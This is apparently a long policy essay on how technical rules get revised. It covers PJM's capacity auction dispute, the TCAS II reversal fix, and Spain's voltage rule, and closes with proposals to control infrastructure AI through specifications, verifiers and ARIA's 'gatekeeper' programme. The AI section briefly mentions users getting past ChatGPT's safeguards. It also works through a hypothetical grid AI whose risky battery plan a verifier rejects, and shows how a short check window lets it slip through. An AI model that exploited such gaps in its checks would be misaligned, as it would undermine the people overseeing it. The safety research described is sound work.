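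The Third Circuit disagreed in *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, decided in March 2024. It used a definition FERC had proposed, under which a rule is retroactive if it changes the past legal consequences of past actions. PJM's rules required it to calculate and publish the requirement before the auction, and stated that this figure "will be used". The past action was publishing the figure, and its legal consequence was that PJM had to use it. The court added that the doctrine applies however unfair the result.

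The court let the new rule stand for later auctions, but PJM had to finish this one with the original requirement. The offers in DPL South then fell short, and the price rose to the cap. PJM spent an extra $182.8 million to buy 1.9% more capacity. When FERC dealt with the consequences in 2024, its chairman called the result "painful and unacceptable" but went along with it.

The power companies have a better case than the bill suggests. Their offers were binding, and a company that tried to withdraw could face large penalties. If the operator can change an input after seeing the offers, sellers have to worry that it will do so whenever prices are high, and they may ask for more money next time or build elsewhere. PJM's change also allowed only a lower requirement, not a higher one. Troutman Energy Report's *Third Circuit Upholds PJM Capacity Market Change but Prevents Retroactive Application*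 (2024) notes the court's concern that customers themselves could suffer if people lost confidence in the market.

However, this argument supports holding PJM to its published rules, not the price itself. Nobody had decided that the zone needed backup for plants that were not taking part. A higher price could encourage construction in a zone that was short of capacity, but much of this zone's apparent shortage came from PJM's mistaken forecast.

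### Can customers get the money back?

In April 2024, state agencies and electricity buyers asked FERC to replace the new result with the original one. They relied on a different provision, section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets FERC change an existing rate that is unjust or unreasonable. FERC refused because it thought the Third Circuit had already settled the matter.

A second appeals court ruled in January 2026 that FERC had misread that decision. Judge Henderson (2026), in *Maryland Office of People's Counsel v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the Third Circuit had considered only whether PJM could change its rules in the middle of the auction, not whether FERC could later change the resulting price. Section 206 allows some customer refunds that lower a rate after the fact, so a refund can't be ruled out just because it is retroactive. The court cancelled FERC's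 orders rejecting the complaint and sent the case back, but it did not decide that these customers should get a refund.

PJM had tried to prevent the high price, but now it opposed undoing it. In comments to FERC, PJM (2026) argued that refunds cannot go back further than the date of the complaint, and that by then the rate was long settled. The dispute has produced three different views of when it became too late to change the rules:

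| Event | Date | Who put the cut-off here |
|---|---|---|
| PJM published the requirement | 29 August 2022 | Third Circuit |
| Sellers could no longer withdraw offers | 13 December 2022 | PJM, in 2026 |
| PJM announced prices and commitments | 27 February 2023 | FERC, in 2023 |

The customers complained after all three dates but before the plants began providing the capacity in June 2024, so they can argue that every payment they want refunded came after their complaint. PJM replies that the payments only carried out a bargain that sellers could not withdraw from after December 2022.

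PJM also opposed a refund on practical grounds. By April 2026 the plants had provided the capacity, customers had paid for it, and some sellers had spent money on maintenance or replacement capacity. PJM compared a refund to trying to "unscramble an egg that was already consumed". Demand from data centres was growing faster than supply, and PJM feared that investors would stay away if they thought FERC might take back their earnings.

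Its most specific example was a power station called Vienna. In March 2023, after the lower price came out, the owner applied to close two units. It withdrew the application in February 2025, after the higher price came out. This fits PJM's argument, but the withdrawal came nearly eleven months after the Third Circuit's decision, and the owner may have had other reasons.

Most sellers have a weaker claim to have relied on the higher price. PJM had given out commitments at the lower price in February 2023 and bought only 1.9% more capacity in the second calculation, so most of the extra money presumably went to plants already committed to do the same work for less. Refunds could, however, hurt the sellers of the additional capacity. In the invented zone, the company that offered 20 MW at $120 would lose money if FERC cut its payment to $70. PJM raised this problem too, but it would be a reason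 to protect those sellers, not necessarily to refuse every refund.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC secures federal appeals court victory on capacity market mistake* presents the question as whether customers should pay for capacity that PJM "did not even need". FERC has usually refused to rerun markets. In 2008 it rejected a complaint about the results of PJM's first four capacity auctions because nobody had broken the rules and people had relied on the prices. A forecasting error in one zone is a narrower problem than a general complaint that prices are too high, so FERC could grant a refund here without inviting a challenge to every auction. It would still have to explain the difference convincingly, and investors might not believe it.

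### Deciding in advance who may override the result

People have less reason to argue about the wording of an exact rule, but they still argue about the inputs, the exceptions and who may override the result. Drafters should settle as much of this as they can before anyone knows who will gain.

The timing of a rule can matter more than its content. The court struck down PJM's new rule for an auction in progress but accepted it for later ones, where sellers know about it before they make an offer. PJM could have avoided the dispute by adopting the same rule a year earlier. It might have noticed the need for the rule by running the formula repeatedly, leaving out a different large plant each time. In the invented zone, the price would have jumped from $70 to $400 in that test.

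Building a foreseeable correction into the formula is better than leaving it to somebody's judgement. A rule could require the operator to recalculate the backup from the plants that made offers, and to apply the result whether it raises or lowers the requirement. Sellers would then have less reason to suspect the operator of adjusting the inputs to get the price it wanted.

Some mistakes can't be foreseen, so the rules also need a short period for corrections between the calculation and the announcement. FERC's chairman urged grid operators to add one. The rules should name the person who may make corrections, list the kinds of error that qualify, and set a date after which the result stands. They should also make the operator publish the original figure, the corrected figure and the reason for the change, because otherwise sellers cannot tell an honest correction from a convenient one.

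If companies will use an exception repeatedly, as with footnote b, somebody other than the company that benefits should approve each use. The people who bear the risk should hear about it beforehand, which did not happen with the California pump operators. The standards body should also keep a public count of uses. If planners keep asking for 74 MW under a 75 MW ceiling, they have probably started to treat the exception as an allowance.

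## Revising a rule after an accident or near miss

PJM noticed its bad input before announcing any prices. A fault in a rule that thousands of aircraft or power plants already follow takes much longer to fix, even after experts have written a correction. European analysts found a fault in TCAS II in early 2000, but airlines in Europe had until December 2015 to install the fix on existing aircraft.

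### Two aircraft descending together

When two aircraft with TCAS II are on course to collide, their units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". They can still collide if one crew does the opposite. Suppose both aircraft are level at 36,000 feet. A controller notices the conflict late and tells the first crew to descend. At the same moment, TCAS tells the first crew to climb and the second to descend. If the first crew obeys the controller and the second obeys TCAS, both aircraft descend. After half a minute at 1,500 feet per minute, both will be at 35,250 feet and still on course to collide.

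The remedy is a reversal, in which TCAS swaps the two instructions. The second crew then climbs, and the first is already descending. Version 7.0, which became the standard in 2000, was the first that could reverse an advisory when both aircraft carried TCAS. Chabert (2004), in *SIR Final Report*, and Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, describe three features of its design that could prevent a reversal in this situation:

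- Each unit assumed that its own pilot was following the advisory. The first aircraft's unit would keep predicting a successful climb while the aircraft was descending.
- TCAS could not reverse while the aircraft were at almost the same altitude.
- Only the aircraft with the lower transponder address could start a reversal.

Each makes some sense alone. The last one, for example, stops two units from issuing contradictory reversals. The problem arose when they applied together and a pilot obeyed the controller.

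A project run by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, predicted the fault from simulations. The team drafted a correction, change proposal 112 (CP112), later in 2000. Analysts had already seen a similar problem in 1995 with an older version of TCAS II, when only one of the two aircraft carried the system.

### Yaizu and Überlingen

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, nearly collided near Yaizu, Japan. The controller told the 747's crew to descend at the moment TCAS told them to climb. According to the ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), the 747's pilot could see the DC-10's contrail and believed the controller had taken that aircraft into account. He descended, and so did the DC-10, whose crew were following TCAS. The crews swerved at the last moment, and the aircraft passed about 130 feet apart vertically. The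 two aircraft were carrying 677 people, and the manoeuvre injured 100 of those on the 747.

EUROCONTROL's analysts later counted this as a case of the reversal fault, but both aircraft carried the older version 6.04a, which could not reverse an advisory against another aircraft with TCAS. The near miss was good evidence that a pilot might obey a controller instead of TCAS, but it was not a test of version 7.0. Better evidence came from incidents over Belgium, France and Germany in the next thirteen months.

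On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they kept descending after their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an instruction to climb. The 757's crew followed TCAS instructions to descend and then to descend faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing 71 people. Both aircraft had TCAS version 7.0, and neither unit reversed its instruction.

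The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, reported EUROCONTROL's finding that TCAS with CP112 would have issued a reversal, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if the 757's crew had followed it. They would also have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS's original instructions.

A much cheaper fix was therefore to tell pilots to obey TCAS when it contradicts a controller. The international rules on this were unclear at the time of the Yaizu near miss. Japanese investigators asked for TCAS to take precedence, but Fullbrook (2002) reported their request only after the Überlingen collision. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, later amended its rules to make TCAS's precedence explicit.

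No committee was likely to approve CP112 and get it into both aircraft in the seventeen months between the two events, but a temporary instruction to pilots needed no new equipment. It would have given the Tupolev's crew a clear rule to follow, though it would not have guaranteed that they obeyed TCAS.

### From a change proposal to version 7.1

CP112 was not ready to install. It improved only half of the relevant encounters, because it still let only one of the two aircraft start a reversal. It also had some bad effects in one class of encounter in a model of US airspace. The European team therefore spent 2003 and 2004 on an improved version, CP112E, which stops assuming that the pilot is complying once the aircraft's vertical speed indicates otherwise. It also relaxes the restriction on reversing at similar altitudes and bypasses the rule about transponder addresses when it predicts a collision.

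RTCA reconvened its TCAS committee, SC-147, in 2004 to examine the proposal. Researchers in the United States and Europe ran millions of simulated encounters, including five million with manoeuvres timed to be hardest for TCAS to handle. Others reviewed the proposed pseudocode by hand and found a few significant logical errors. Checking a fix this carefully is worth the time because a mistake in the fix could also kill people.

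The most useful test compared the risk of upgrading with the risk of not upgrading. New logic may prevent some collisions but cause others that the old logic would have prevented. Zeitlin and colleagues report that if every pilot obeyed every advisory, upgrading would be slightly more dangerous, though both risks would be tiny. Upgrading became safer once pilots ignored more than about 1% of advisories. At a more realistic rate of noncompliance, keeping the old logic was about seven times as risky as upgrading. Pilots in European airspace were ignoring about 20% of advisories. A comparison like this is easy to argue about productively, because an opponent of the upgrade has to claim that pilots comply at least 99% of the time.

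Meanwhile, analysts had found another fault. The TCAS instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008) reports that pilots did the opposite in nearly 5% of cases at several European airlines. In 2003, an Airbus crew over France who should have slowed their climb to 1,000 feet per minute increased it to more than 6,000. They overshot their assigned altitude by 1,200 feet and came within 300 feet vertically of another Airbus.

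The confusing phrase had itself replaced "Reduce climb", because some pilots had heard only "climb". The committee replaced all these advisories with "Level off, level off", which is much harder to misunderstand. This change and CP112E went into version 7.1. RTCA approved the new standard in June 2008 and EUROCAE in September, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*, an aviation reference page.

### One collision every three years, or every 21?

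The case for making version 7.1 compulsory depended on how often the old version would lead to a collision. The European estimate began with one large airline, which had two reversal failures in fourteen months while flying 30,190 hours a month. That is one failure every 211,330 hours. From how close the aircraft came in known incidents, the analysts estimated a 0.46% chance that a failure would end in a collision. Aircraft flew about 12.5 million hours a year in European airspace, so the expected number of collisions was

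12,500,000 ÷ 211,330 × 0.0046 = 0.27 a year,

or roughly one every four years. Adding the risk from the misunderstood advisories made it one every three years.

The analysts had only two failures from which to estimate the frequency, so their 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.57 to 17 failures per million flight hours. With those limits, the same formula gives anywhere from one collision every thirty years to one a year, even if the 0.46% is exactly right.

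In March 2010 the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed to make version 7.1 compulsory. EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2010-03* (2010) includes the FAA's objection that the true figure was about one collision every 21 years. The FAA agreed with the Europeans about how often the reversal problem occurred, but researchers at Lincoln Laboratory had concluded that the European analysis overstated the rate of near mid-air collisions by a factor of 8 to 16. The FAA had also found no US pilots who unintentionally did the opposite of what an "adjust vertical speed" instruction required.

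The FAA added that almost eight years had passed since Überlingen without another such collision. If collisions happen at random and average one every three years, the chance of eight years without one is about 7%, so this was good evidence that the European figure was too high. EUROCONTROL had by then lowered it. *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) added data from 2009 and arrived at one collision every 7.5 years. The chance of eight years without a collision is 34% at that rate and 68% at the FAA's, so the absence of collisions could do little to show which of the two was right.

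The answer may not have mattered much. The European studies assumed that regulators would tolerate at most one catastrophic event caused by equipment per billion flight hours. If the FAA's figure applies to 12.5 million flight hours a year, it works out to 3.8 per billion, nearly four times that limit.

### Who had to install it, and by when

EASA had proposed that new aircraft should have version 7.1 from March 2012 and existing ones from March 2014. ICAO's dates were January 2014 and January 2017. EASA received 175 comments, and everyone who wrote about safety agreed the new version was better. The dispute was mostly about cost and timing.

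IATA, the international airline association, estimated that converting half of the world's fleet would cost at least €870 million. Of this, €840 million came from its assumption that half of those aircraft would need new hardware, at €150,000 each. A software update cost about €9,000. EASA believed that very few aircraft needed extensive hardware changes, so counting the affected units could have settled much of the disagreement.

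A better objection came from ATA (2010), the US airlines' association, which expected airlines to have to modify the same equipment again within a few years for ADS-B and asked for a single upgrade. Boeing wanted version 7.1 to be optional and thought that "level off" could cause needlessly abrupt manoeuvres. IATA and the FAA recommended more pilot training, and the FAA cited evidence that getting both crews to comply would reduce risk far more than the new logic. EASA replied that earlier training campaigns had made little difference.

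The European airlines' association supported a quick change. It proposed allowing two years to update aircraft that needed only new software and five years for those that needed new hardware, from when manufacturers published the instructions. EASA rejected this because late instructions would have delayed the whole programme. EASA's *Opinion No 05/2010* (2010) kept the 2012 date for new aircraft but set a deadline of 1 December 2015 for all existing ones. EASA did not wait for the FAA, which had no clear plans to require the new version. The Commission adopted the regulation in December 2011.

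Two deadlines for existing aircraft, an early one for software and a later one for hardware, would probably have been better than a single late one. With one late deadline, airlines that needed only a €9,000 update could wait as long as those that needed new hardware. Chabert and Drévillon had modelled fifteen schedules and warned that airlines tend to wait until a deadline is close. They also found that changing only new aircraft would not improve safety in the short term.

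### A limit on advice near the ground

TCAS II has another limitation, which mattered when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington on 29 January 2025. Close to the ground, the system can warn pilots about traffic but does not tell them to climb or descend, because an instruction to descend could send an aircraft into the ground. But pilots learn not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic warning alone, as the NTSB (2026) explained at its board meeting on the accident.

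NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the airliner's TCAS worked as designed but that its altitude limit kept it from issuing an instruction. As with the Airbus in Warsaw, the equipment met its specification when people needed it to do something else.

TCAS was the last layer of protection, and several others had already failed. The helicopter was above the maximum altitude for its route, and a blocked radio transmission kept its crew from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the airliner, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*. Helicopters had often exceeded their altitude limits near the airport, but the army had no programme that would have revealed this. Investigators thought the versions of ACAS X for airliners and helicopters could have significantly reduced the risk.

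Nearly all the recommendations in NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) are still open, and the main change to equipment rules so far is the agreement in Congress on ADS-B In. ALPA's *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) notes that the Senate had unanimously passed an earlier bill on this in December 2025. The two chambers took another year to agree, and the deadline for aircraft owners would fall almost seven years after the collision. The agreement does not require ACAS X. In Europe, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011), as amended, accepts the airliner version of ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1 but does not require it.

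### Spain's voltage rule

The voltage on a power grid depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. A plant can lower the voltage nearby by absorbing reactive power or raise it by supplying more. Spain's voltage control rule, operating procedure P.O. 7.4, dates from 2000 and relied on conventional power stations to adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed.

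Wind and solar plants generally kept their reactive power at a fixed proportion of their output instead. For example, a solar farm that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 if it cuts its output to 50 MW because the price has fallen, even if the local voltage is already too high. A plant that actively controlled voltage would absorb more.

Spain's regulator, the CNMC, ran pilot projects before it revised P.O. 7.4. In one of them, industrial customers adjusted their reactive power substantially when they had a financial incentive. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, used this experience to submit a new proposal in March 2024, which included payments for plants that actively control voltage (CNMC, 2025). The CNMC approved the revised rule on 12 June 2025, fifteen months after the proposal and several weeks after the nationwide blackout in Spain and Portugal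 on 28 April.

Testing the payments was reasonable, since customers would have to fund them. But many wind and solar plants were technically able to control voltage sooner, and the CNMC could perhaps have let some of them do so under temporary terms while it worked out what to pay.

#### What the inquiries found

In the Iberian blackout, the voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. A European panel of 49 experts concluded that many factors interacted, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid cuts in generators' output, and generators disconnecting, according to a summary by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* counts at least fifteen factors. The Spanish government's committee also found several causes, including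 inadequate control of reactive power, according to WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*.

The old P.O. 7.4 was therefore part of the problem, but neither inquiry supports blaming the blackout on the rule alone. Nobody can know whether approving the new version in 2024 would have prevented the blackout, because plants would still have needed time to connect and pass tests.

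Companies disagree about who broke the old rule. Red Eléctrica has argued that some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than P.O. 7.4 required. The utilities that own such plants reply that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few of them that day. Renewable energy associations said in a statement published by Strategic Energy that their members "were not legally allowed to participate" in voltage control at the time. A government decree in June 2025 ordered the CNMC to inspect compliance with the voltage rules and called for more transparent data (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2025). Inspectors can settle such a dispute only if they have precise recordings from each plant and a rule that defines how much reactive power the plant should have absorbed and how quickly.

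#### Putting the revised rule into practice

Under the revised procedure, a plant that provides active control must follow voltage targets that Red Eléctrica sends it. Red Eléctrica told a working group in 2026 that many renewable plants could control voltage but could not yet receive those targets. As of July 2026, thirteen months after approval, 77 of the 334 plants that had applied to provide the service had taken the test and 35 had passed, according to BOE (2026). Plants that pass get priority when the operator decides whose power to use, and more favourable rules on how fast they may change their output. The CNMC said these advantages had helped speed up testing. The power company Naturgy is challenging the rule in court, according to CNMC's *Resolución de 15 de octubre de 2025* (2025).

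Temporary measures were much quicker. In October 2025 the CNMC responded to sharp voltage swings by changing other operating procedures, including some that control how plants are scheduled. Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026), a law firm, explains that the changes took effect for 30 days from 21 October and could be extended 15 days at a time, up to a maximum of three months. The CNMC had to decide repeatedly whether they were still necessary. Before they expired on 19 January 2026, Red Eléctrica discussed a longer-lasting version with market participants and the CNMC consulted its electricity advisory council.

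### Planning for the next revision

The table compares how long each fault lasted after people knew about it. The North American entry is the ride-through problem that led to PRC-029-1.

| Fault | Known by | Revised rule approved | Fix in service | Time since fault was known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II does not reverse its advice | Early 2000 | September 2008 | December 2015, in Europe | Nearly 16 years |
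| Pilots misunderstand "adjust vertical speed" | 2003 | September 2008 | December 2015, in Europe | About 12 years |
| Solar and wind plants disconnect during faults, North America | 2016 | July 2025 | Some older plants exempt | At least 9 years to approval |
| Wind and solar plants do not actively control voltage, Spain | March 2024 or earlier | June 2025 | 35 plants by July 2026 | Over 2 years, unfinished |
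| TCAS II gives no instructions near the ground | January 2025 or earlier | None | ACAS X still optional | Nearly 2 years, unfinished |

It took about four years for RTCA to reconvene its committee to work on the reversal fix, four for the committees to finish, three for a European regulation to follow, and four more for airlines to install the fix. Faster agreement on the text could have shortened only part of that delay. Regulators could have started drafting the legal requirement while the committees were still testing, and manufacturers could have begun counting the units that needed new hardware.

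Anyone with a recorded failure or a repeatable simulation should be able to propose a revision. EUROCONTROL's analysts proposed one, CP112, but the SC-147 committee was not meeting. A standards body can keep proposals from going unanswered by naming someone who must respond to each one by a set date, even after the committee has finished its work. In Spain, the grid operator drafts changes and the regulator decides on them, so a plant owner who spots a fault in a rule needs a way to reach the regulator if the operator disagrees.

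The body should also decide how much evidence each step requires, and no step should require an accident. A credible simulation of a fault should be enough to start looking for it in service. Looking takes little effort, and Zeitlin and colleagues note that investigators found reversal failures wherever they had a monitoring programme. One or two confirmed failures should be enough to start drafting a fix, without waiting for a precise estimate of how often they happen. Before adoption, the drafters should show that the new rule is safer than the old one under realistic assumptions, including imperfect compliance.

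Existing equipment is the hardest part of revising a rule, because its owners bought it in good faith. NERC exempted some older solar and wind plants whose hardware could not comply, while the EU set a deadline for every airliner to upgrade its TCAS logic. The stricter approach suits TCAS because a single old unit can endanger two aircraft, and replacing it costs far less than rebuilding a power plant. It also helps if the fix brings some benefit before everyone has it. In one set of Lincoln Laboratory simulations where one crew ignored TCAS, 23.1% of near collisions remained when both aircraft had the old logic, 21.7% when one had the new logic, and 20.2% when both did. The first airlines to upgrade therefore got about half the benefit without waiting for the others.

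## Applying the procedure to AI systems that run infrastructure

Collision avoidance units and drug pumps follow rules that engineers settled before installation. An AI system running part of a power grid could choose actions that nobody had considered, and its developer might replace it with a new version within months. Some researchers therefore propose that AI should act in critical systems only after the people affected have agreed on a specification and a computer has checked a proof that the AI meets it.

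### The proposal

In 2022 David Dalrymple (davidad) sketched such an arrangement in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Stakeholders would first agree on which principles and outcomes were negotiable. AI tools would help experts build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and help stakeholders express their wishes in terms of that model. A program called a bargaining solver would then calculate what each stakeholder stood to gain or lose from each plan. It would choose a plan for which any alternative that was better for one stakeholder would be worse for another. Finally, the stakeholders would compare the chosen plan with what would happen without it, and vote on whether to use it.

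Dalrymple now calls that draft largely outdated, but its main parts survive in later work. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can check.

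The world model contains the environment assumptions, and the safety specification is closer to what engineers call a requirement.

The verifier may produce a complete proof or only an upper limit on the probability of failure. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. An AI that nobody trusts can therefore search for the proof, as long as people trust the checker. People still have to choose the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues write that it should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation.

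They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release.

ARIA, the British research funding agency, backed this approach with £59 million and made Dalrymple the first director of its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes the intended product as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use a world model and specifications to keep other AI systems' behaviour safe.

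### A battery under AI control

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, gives one example of a specification: an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability of harm when the AI carries out its plan, and p₀ is the probability when it does nothing, the rule is

p − p₀ ≤ d,

where d is the extra risk that the parties will accept.

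The town in the earlier example has two 100 MW power lines and is 20 MW short in the evening if one of them fails. Suppose it now has a battery that can cover the shortfall until a generator starts, and an AI decides when to charge the battery and when to sell its energy. Harm means that at least one customer loses power against their will before midnight, and the parties have set d at 10 in a million.

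The chance that a line fails during the evening is 1 in 10,000, and the battery fails to respond 2% of the time. If the AI does nothing, the existing controls keep the battery full and discharge it when a line fails. The probability of harm is then 0.0001 × 0.02, or 2 in a million. (The example ignores the chance that both lines fail.)

The AI proposes to sell all the battery's energy at noon, when the price is high and the town draws only 90 MW. The battery would be empty in the evening, so any line failure would cut off customers, and the probability of harm would rise to 100 in a million. The extra risk is 98 in a million, so the verifier rejects the plan.

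The AI then proposes to sell at noon and recharge by five o'clock. If the recharge has a 5% chance of failing completely, the probability of harm is 0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or 6.9 in a million. The extra risk is 4.9 in a million, so the verifier accepts this plan.

The result depends on the period the rule covers and the baseline it uses, which a committee could easily overlook. Suppose the rule covered only the next hour. At noon, the verifier would allow the first plan because selling the energy would cause no harm within the hour. By evening, the battery would be empty, and doing nothing would be as dangerous as anything the AI was likely to propose. Every hourly check would pass, although the AI had made a power cut fifty times as likely. To prevent this, the rule has to cover the whole day and compare the AI's plan with what the old controls would have done since the morning.

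The rule also treats a ten-minute cut to a few streets and a blackout of the whole town as the same harm. ARIA's call for proposals asked for ways to find out what "societal risk curves" people would accept. These curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries already use, show how often accidents of each size may happen, with size usually measured in deaths. The town might accept a small power cut once in ten years but a total blackout only once in a thousand years.

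### What the parties would have to agree on

The example suggests a list of decisions for the people who run, regulate and depend on the grid:

- whether an AI should do this job at all;
- which harms count, and how much worse a large one is than a small one;
- what "doing nothing" means, and over what period to make the comparison;
- how much extra risk is acceptable, and whether it may all fall on the same neighbourhood;
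- which equipment failures and human mistakes the world model must include;
- which protections to keep when one of the assumptions turns out to be false;
- who must approve a new version of the AI or the world model.

The first item is whether to use AI at all. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that people should be able to decide against using AI before anyone asks them how to configure it. They count everyone the system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public.

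Parties could settle a single number, such as d, by taking the median of their proposals. Suppose five parties propose 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50 in a million. The median is 5. If the party that wants 10 asks for 1,000, the median is still 5, but the average rises from 13.6 to more than 200. Parties therefore gain nothing by exaggerating if each only wants the result to be as close as possible to its own figure. But the right value of d depends on which harms the parties count, and Bachmann and colleagues treat how to choose measures and thresholds together as an open problem.

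Some industries already have numerical limits to start from. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Developers of the most advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds instead. They take extra precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things, without estimating how likely or severe the harm would be.

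Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that should be made democratically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides some evidence for this, as it found no sign that one developer had asked the public how much risk they would accept or asked regulators what counts as acceptable. A grid operator that buys a model from such a developer should therefore not assume that the developer's thresholds reflect what the operator's customers would tolerate.

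The decision about failed assumptions is the easiest to put off. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) studies how a computer can weaken a specification when the world stops behaving as expected. Sometimes there are several ways to do this, each of which gives up a different guarantee. The paper concludes that there is no principled basis for choosing between them unless somebody has supplied priorities. In its example, one option is better because it still keeps a pump off during a methane leak, when running it could cause an explosion. Most people would agree with that choice, but they would find it harder to decide whether a grid AI that has lost half its sensors should protect the hospital's supply or the transformers that everyone will need tomorrow.

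### Why ARIA changed direction

ARIA has moved away from demonstrating any of this on physical infrastructure. The programme was meant to demonstrate gatekeepers in critical industries, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through them. An earlier version of ARIA's thesis also discussed working with other countries, perhaps through joint workshops and shared funding.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped an £18 million funding round for the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon exist anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking formal models instead.

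ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. ARIA shifted the focus to cybersecurity and gave £22 million to eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure. The first-round projects on physical systems are continuing to their planned end. One of those teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled the processes they described. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

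Ammann judges in the thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, but does not explain why. A plausible reason is the spread of openly available models. A gatekeeper can restrain only the AI systems that people connect to it, and anyone who can download a powerful model can run it without a gatekeeper.

This objection is weaker for a power grid than for the world as a whole. A grid operator decides which software may send commands to its equipment, so it can insist on a gatekeeper even if nobody else does. It would still have to defend itself against hostile AI from outside, which ARIA's new work could help it do. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now rely on.

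The thesis leaves open how to make choices about acceptable risk legitimate to the people they affect, and how to bargain over those choices when nobody fully knows what those people want. It also leaves open how a regulator can be sure that a proof concerns the system actually in use, possibly without seeing confidential details. ARIA set aside £3.4 million for social scientists and others to work on such questions. Its *Safeguarded AI* page on the funded teams lists six, with subjects ranging from AI that follows the law to public deliberation about specifications. ARIA had expected to invite proposals around late 2026 for a further £1 million of research on the effects on society, but in December 2026 the only open call on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page was for cybersecurity.

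### Giving a minority a veto

One of the six teams has published a method that a committee could try now. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a group should consent to when its members disagree, for example which actions an automated grid may take without human approval. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The method may then approve all, some or none of the options.

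A simple majority rule would let most of the town approve an action that always puts the same district at risk. Dong and colleagues therefore propose the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, under which a group can block an option if all its members find the option unacceptable and

size of the group ÷ number of voters who accept the option > 1 − b,

where b is the share of all options that every member of the group prefers to this one.

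Suppose 100 people vote on ten actions, one of which is to cut off the northern district first in an emergency. The 80 people who live elsewhere accept it, but the 20 who live in the district reject it and rank it last. The 20 all prefer the other nine actions, so b is 0.9 and the right-hand side is 0.1. The left-hand side is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, so they can block the action. They could also block their second-worst option, but not their third-worst, because the right-hand side would then be 0.3. The rule also blocks any action that fewer than half of the voters accept.

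This protects people who share an objection better than it protects people who each object for a different reason. If the 20 opponents were scattered around the town and could not agree on which actions were better, b would be small and they could not block anything together.

In practice, adding near-duplicate options can weaken a minority's power to block under this formula. Suppose somebody adds ten slightly different ways of cutting off the northern district first, and the other 80 voters accept them all. The district now rejects 11 of the 20 options, but its residents can block only the worst four, so the other seven get through. Somebody neutral should therefore draw up the list of options and merge those that are nearly the same.

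Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets, including political surveys, ratings of AI answers to ethical questions, and views on who should receive a donated kidney. Under their basic standard for minority protection, a minority should be able to block certain options. A simple majority approved at least one such option in 50 of the 319 cases about AI answers and 37 of the 60 about kidneys, while the new rule never did. A stricter version of the new rule also removes options when clearly better ones exist, but in the kidney cases it often left only about one option. That might suit a choice between patients, but a grid AI needs several permitted actions in case the best one is unavailable.

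None of the data came from people choosing how to run infrastructure, and the researchers assume that voters answer honestly. But a company that sells batteries could mark every action that uses fewer batteries as unacceptable. A committee could try the method as a straw poll first, because an unexpected veto would at least show which group the committee had failed to consult.

The same project supported *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), which analyses two methods of training AI on people's preferences by treating the methods as voting systems.

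### Objections to specifying AI behaviour

#### The world is too complicated to model

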